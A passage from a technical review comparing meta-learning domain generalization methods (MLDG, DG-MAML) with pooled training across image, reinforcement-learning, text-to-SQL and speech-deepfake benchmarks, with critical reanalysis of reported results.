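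More recent work on language models also finds that improvements shrink farther from the training data. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) grouped test data by how close it was in meaning to the training data. Models tuned by reinforcement learning improved on the closest group, but the gain shrank with distance and became a substantial loss on the farthest group, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

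*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compares ways to make a model answer English questions from the perspective of another language's speakers. Two of them, steering the model's internal activations and fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, worked mainly on the kind of factual benchmark they had been tuned on. On a broader set of cultural choices, a written prompt raised the share of answers from the intended perspective to 86.0%. The paper suggests that the prompt may have transferred better because it drew on something the model had already learned.

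In all 69 GENIES shifts, unlike in the deployment that motivates them, people can tell which response is right. A method could do well on all of them by learning to imitate human judgement, but this would stop working where human judgement fails. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding tasks at which language models already outperform people but the correct answer is still available. Their example is predicting the next word of a text, which anyone can check by reading on.

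## Whether training on simulated shifts beats pooled training

Pooled training already learns from every training domain and is much faster, so a developer needs a reason to train on simulated shifts instead, even when they resemble the real one. In the first comparisons, training on simulated shifts beat pooled training by several points. In later comparisons with stronger baselines, the differences were mostly small, although a few results with many training domains are more encouraging.

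### The first results on PACS

Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures showing seven kinds of subject, such as dogs, guitars and houses. They trained on three of the four picture styles and tested on the fourth, using AlexNet, a 2012 image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The table shows accuracy on the style left out of training.

| Hidden style | Pooled training | MLDG with $\alpha=0$ | MLDG |
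|---|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 64.91% | 64.37% | 66.23% |
| Cartoons | 64.28% | 65.39% | 66.88% |
| Photos | 86.67% | 86.67% | 88.00% |
| Sketches | 53.08% | 55.29% | 58.96% |
| Average | 67.24% | 67.93% | 70.01% |

The middle column shows results without the trial step. The algorithm still splits the styles and adds the two losses, but it computes both at the same parameters, so the alignment term vanishes. This version beat pooled training by 0.7 points. About a quarter of MLDG's 2.8-point gain therefore comes from how it samples and weights the domains, and the rest comes from the trial step.

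The ablation doesn't show that the trial step has to cross from one style to another, because a trial step between two random groups of pictures would also favour parameters at which gradients agree. Random groups made Fish less accurate on PACS but not on VLCS, so whether the step has to cross styles may depend on the dataset.

Sketches account for more than half of MLDG's average gain. If we treat the four styles as a random sample, the average gain has a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 6.2. Li and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between training runs.

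### Cart-pole and mountain car

In cart-pole, the score is the number of steps before the pole falls, up to a limit of 200. Li and colleagues chose six of nine domains at random, trained on 500 games in each, and tested on the other three. They repeated this ten times. In one version the domains differ only in pole length, and in another they also differ in cart mass.

| Training | Only pole length varies | Pole length and cart mass vary |
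|---|---|---|
| One random domain, same number of games | 133.7 ± 6.8 | 98.2 ± 20.4 |
| Pooled | 97.4 ± 73.5 | 144.2 ± 9.2 |
| MLDG | 165.3 ± 3.4 | 170.8 ± 9.9 |

Li and colleagues don't define the ± figures. The 73.5 can't be a standard error over ten repeats, because that would imply a standard deviation of 232, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 200. If the figures are standard deviations, MLDG's lead is about 2.9 standard errors in the first version and 6.2 in the second.

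The lead of 27 steps in the second version is stronger evidence than the lead of 68 steps in the first. In the first version, pooled training must have done very badly in some of the repeats, and on average it did worse than training on a single random domain. Part of the 68-step lead may therefore exist because pooled training sometimes failed to learn the game. Its results were much steadier in the second version.

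The experiments also included mountain car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and the height of the mountains varies. Pooled training and MLDG each failed 5% of games. In the games they completed, MLDG needed 126 steps on average and pooled training 141. A variant of MLDG that penalizes long virtual target gradients did even better than MLDG at pole balancing when only the pole length varied, lasting 175.3 steps, but it failed every game of mountain car.

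### DG-MAML on new databases

Wang and colleagues compared their parsers over three training runs. The table shows accuracy on the development databases with 95% intervals. The parser in the second row has no features for matching question words to column names, and such matching isn't available in Chinese Spider either.

| Benchmark | Pooled training | DG-FMAML (first-order) | DG-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
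| Spider | 55.6% ± 0.5 | 56.8% ± 1.2 | 58.0% ± 0.8 |
| Spider, no name matching | 38.2% ± 1.0 | 41.8% ± 1.5 | 43.5% ± 0.9 |
| Chinese Spider | 29.7% ± 1.1 | 32.5% ± 1.3 | 34.3% ± 0.9 |

DG-MAML gained 2.4, 5.3 and 4.6 points over pooled training, and its intervals never overlap with those of pooled training. The first-order version achieved between half and about two-thirds of these gains, which is roughly what we would expect if it pushes towards gradient alignment half as strongly. On Spider, its interval overlaps with that of pooled training. All the intervals measure variation between runs, not between databases. The 2.4-point gain on Spider is about 25 of the 1,034 development questions.

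The private test sets provide cleaner evidence, because Wang and colleagues used the development databases to choose settings and models.

| Parser | Gain on development databases | Gain on test databases |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, with BERT | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Chinese Spider | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Chinese Spider, with multilingual BERT | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Most of each gain remains on the test set. The small drop is consistent with the choice of settings having slightly inflated the development scores. These figures come from one selected model of each kind, so they have no intervals.

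Wang and colleagues argue that DG-MAML helps more without name matching because the parser has to rely on the training method to cope with new schemas. Some of the difference arises because a weaker parser has more errors to correct. The three development gains in the first table amount to 5%, 9% and 7% of the errors made by pooled training, and these shares are closer together than the gains in points.

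They also tested whether DG-MAML changed the parser's internal representations of the question and schema. They froze these representations and trained a small classifier on them to predict which columns the correct query uses. With DG-MAML, the classifier's precision on new Spider databases rose from 70.0% to 73.8%, but recall barely moved, from 70.4% to 70.6%. On Chinese Spider, precision rose from 61.5% to 66.8% and recall from 60.4% to 61.2%. The new representations seem to make irrelevant columns easier to rule out, which a parser needs to do when it meets an unfamiliar database.

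### DomainBed gives every method the same chance

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, to run nine algorithms, including MLDG and pooled training, from scratch under the same conditions. It has seven image datasets, each with three to six domains: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, two sets of altered digits (coloured and rotated), Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from cameras in different places) and DomainNet (a much larger collection of pictures in six styles).

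Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn and tried 20 random settings for each algorithm. They then chose among the 20 models by three rules: pooled validation, leave-one-domain-out validation, and validation on labelled examples from the hidden domain. A developer wouldn't have those labelled examples, so they call the third rule an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. Including repeats, they trained 45,900 networks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

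| Rule for choosing the model | Pooled training | MLDG | Best of the nine algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.2% | 64.7% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

On average across the datasets, MLDG and pooled training are within half a point of each other under every rule, and no algorithm beats pooled training by a full point. On PACS, the dataset on which MLDG became known, it trails pooled training under all three rules, by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 points. It leads under all three rules on DomainNet, by 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9 points, and on Office-Home, by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 points. MLDG's small average lead under leave-one-domain-out validation comes mostly from the coloured digits, and would be about 0.1 points without them.

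The rule for choosing the model affected the scores far more than the choice between MLDG and pooled training. A researcher who tuned MLDG with the oracle and pooled training with leave-one-domain-out validation would report a gain of 5.3 points, almost all of it from the difference in tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

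Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than pooled validation, even though it imitates a move to a new domain. For pooled training, the difference is 3.2 points, again mostly because of the coloured digits. That dataset has three domains, and one is held out for testing, so leave-one-domain-out validation has to compare settings using models trained on a single domain. Accuracy is 34.2%, compared with 52.0% under pooled validation. On the other six datasets, the average difference is 0.8 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that their result doesn't make pooled validation the right rule in general.

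### Why the early gains shrank

Pooled training itself had improved, from an average accuracy of 67.2% on PACS in Li and colleagues' experiments to 85.7% in DomainBed. That rise is several times larger than MLDG's original gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect the main causes were a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning, and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. For the rotated digits, they also used more training data than earlier studies. They didn't test these causes separately.

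Augmentation may matter especially for image styles. DomainBed randomly changes the colours of training pictures and turns one in ten grey, which makes colour a less reliable cue. Pooled training's accuracy on sketches, the style that supplied over half of MLDG's original gain, rose from 53.1% to 79.1%. If MLDG had helped mainly by making AlexNet rely less on colour and texture, augmentation would have left it with little to add. This is only a guess, because the network and the tuning also changed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their result doesn't refute the earlier work and that other methods might also improve with the same techniques.

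DomainBed is good evidence that MLDG has no large advantage on image datasets with a handful of domains, but it is poor evidence about a dataset like Spider. Hiding one style of PACS leaves three, which can form only six virtual tasks, each with one or two sources. The styles also aren't random draws from any obvious population, so the representative-shift assumption may be false for PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network trained on realistic pictures should be able to classify cartoons, and say that someone who needed this in practice would label a few cartoons. MLDG could fail to help on such a benchmark and still be useful where the simulated shifts are representative.

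### Fake speech, with the same data for both methods

*Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* compares MLDG with two pooled baselines. MLDG trains on 12 domains, six with original recordings and six with added noise. One baseline pools only the original recordings. The other is a useful control because it pools the same original and noisy recordings that MLDG uses. The detectors combine a pretrained speech encoder of 300 million parameters with one of two classifiers, Conformer-TCM or AASIST.

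The table gives equal error rates, so lower is better. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. The last column gives results for a version of MLDG that uses a running average of the source gradient to remove conflicts between gradients.

| Classifier and test set | Pooled, original data | Pooled, same data as MLDG | MLDG | MLDG with conflict correction |
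|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer-TCM, ASVspoof 2021 | 2.06% | 2.00% | 2.19% | 1.82% |
| Conformer-TCM, In-the-Wild | 7.79% | 7.34% | 6.47% | 5.69% |
| Conformer-TCM, Fake-or-Real | 10.69% | 5.31% | 5.91% | 4.82% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2021 | 3.69% | 2.61% | 2.74% | 1.43% |
| AASIST, In-the-Wild | 10.46% | 7.21% | 7.33% | 4.98% |
| AASIST, Fake-or-Real | 7.47% | 4.90% | 5.81% | 2.87% |

MLDG had lower error than pooled training on the original recordings in five of the six rows, but higher error than pooled training on the same data as MLDG in five of the six. Without the second baseline, the improvement would have been attributed to MLDG, although it came mostly from the noisy recordings.

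The corrected version had the lowest error in every row, often by a wide margin. But the researchers were testing their own method, and they acknowledge that it needs evaluation with several random seeds. Pooled training also used batches of 20 clips, while the methods that split domains used 14.

A second paper from the same group shows why the seeds matter. Qin and colleagues trained an AASIST detector with MLDG on 12 domains built from the same six attack types, with a batch size of 16. The detector's error on Fake-or-Real was 8.48%, compared with 5.81% in the table. This difference between two runs of nominally the same method is larger than most of the differences between methods. MLDG had a higher error than pooled training on the same data in five of the second paper's eight comparisons.

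### More domains and more varied data

The conflict-correction study also has an experiment with 22 domains from three collections of fake speech, using the same pretrained encoder and a third classifier. This experiment is closer to the conditions under which splitting should work, because it has more training domains and they vary more.

| Test set | Pooled training | MLDG | MLDG with conflict correction |
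|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021 | 0.92% | 1.05% | 0.87% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 8.57% | 9.69% | 9.41% |
| CFAD | 24.33% | 24.16% | 23.79% |
| ADD 2023, round 1 | 19.16% | 18.14% | 17.77% |
| ADD 2023, round 2 | 23.23% | 23.03% | 20.28% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.71% | 6.47% | 4.65% |
| CodecFake | 7.66% | 7.24% | 6.85% |
| Fake-or-Real | 4.92% | 4.60% | 4.19% |

Plain MLDG did worse than pooled training on the first two test sets, which are classed in the study as close to the training data, and better on the other six. One of those six, CFAD, comes from a collection that also supplied training data, although its test fakes are of unseen types. The gains on the six averaged only 0.4 points, and the study's description doesn't make clear whether pooled training received the same added noise. Even so, this is the pattern we would expect from a method that prepares a model for unfamiliar domains but makes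 it somewhat worse on familiar ones.

Splitting the training domains can still help when the model is pretrained. On Spider, DG-MAML added 2.1 points both with and without BERT. The conflict-correction study cites 2025 work in which fine-tuning a speech detector with MLDG and LoRA outperformed pooled training on new datasets.

### Familiar sources whose label rates change

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extended DomainBed to text, with nineteen algorithms. MLDG appears in its review of earlier work but isn't one of the nineteen. The closest method with a result is Fish, which, like MLDG, aligns gradients between domains.

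Their benchmark tests a different kind of change, in which the sources are the same in training and deployment but the frequency of the labels within each source changes. In one task, the model detects mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two institutions. During training, about 20% of the notes from one institution and 80% from the other contain such a mention, so the model can do well by recognizing where a note was written. In the main test, the percentages are reversed. The other two tasks are predicting deaths in hospital from notes on patients admitted by different routes, and detecting hate speech from two sources.

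Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of source and label where the model did worst. They tried 16 random settings for each method and ran the best one five times. Averaged over the three tasks, this accuracy was 57% for pooled training and 56% for Fish. Discarding examples until both labels were equally common in each source raised it to 65%, and repeating the rarer examples raised it to 64%.

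For this kind of change, removing the misleading correlation from the training data worked better than aligning gradients. Because it takes little effort, a developer can try it first when the sources are familiar and only their label rates are likely to change. The result doesn't show how Fish or MLDG would do on an unseen institution.

### Simulated shift, regularization or tuning

Training on simulated shifts can beat pooled training even if the simulation itself doesn't help. The trial step could act as a regularizer that reduces overfitting in general, or the new method could have better settings than its baseline. If the simulated shift is responsible, the gain should appear mainly on unseen domains and shrink when random groups of examples replace the domains. A regularizer should also help on familiar domains, and an advantage from tuning should disappear when both methods get the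 same amount of tuning.

Tuning explains much of the confusion among older image results, but probably not the gain from DG-MAML, most of which remained on the private test sets. A weak baseline is a more serious concern. Without BERT, the original RAT-SQL scored 62.7% on Spider's development databases with ordinary training, 4.2 points more than the best version of Wang and colleagues' parser with DG-MAML. But a weak baseline can't explain the gain with BERT, because their parser scored 66.8% before DG-MAML, against 66.0% from the original code, and DG-MAML still added 2.1 points.

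Regularization is harder to rule out. On databases that the parser had seen in training, DG-MAML's 1.1-point gain removed 5.0% of the errors. On unseen databases, the best model's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 58.5%, which removed 4.8% of the errors. By this measure, DG-MAML helped about as much with familiar databases as with new ones. The comparison is rough, because the gain on familiar databases may be partly due to chance. The simulated shift may also still have mattered, since DG-MAML split the data by database even in the experiment on familiar databases, and a parser that relies less on the quirks of each database may do better on all of them.

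Qin and colleagues' second paper compares MLDG more directly with a regularizer, sharpness-aware minimization, which needs no domain labels. It computes each gradient after a short step uphill, which favours parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. Pooled training with this regularizer had a lower error than MLDG on the same data in five of eight comparisons, so plain MLDG had no clear advantage in these experiments. The paper's own method, which combines the MLDG split with an uphill step, did better than sharpness-aware pooled training in six of the eight and tied in one. Splitting may therefore help when combined with the uphill step, although all the results come from one random seed.

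With 22 speech domains, MLDG did worse than pooled training on both of the test sets closest to the training data and better on all six of the others. Regularization alone doesn't readily explain this pattern.

Training two versions of Wang and colleagues' parser would be a good way to separate the two explanations. One version would split the databases into virtual sources and targets, as DG-MAML does, and the other would take the same trial step between random groups of questions that mix all the databases. Both would use the same choices of $\alpha$ and the same number of steps. If splitting by database did better on new databases but not on familiar ones, the simulated shift would be the likely reason. If the two versions did equally well on both, a developer could get the same benefit without domain labels.
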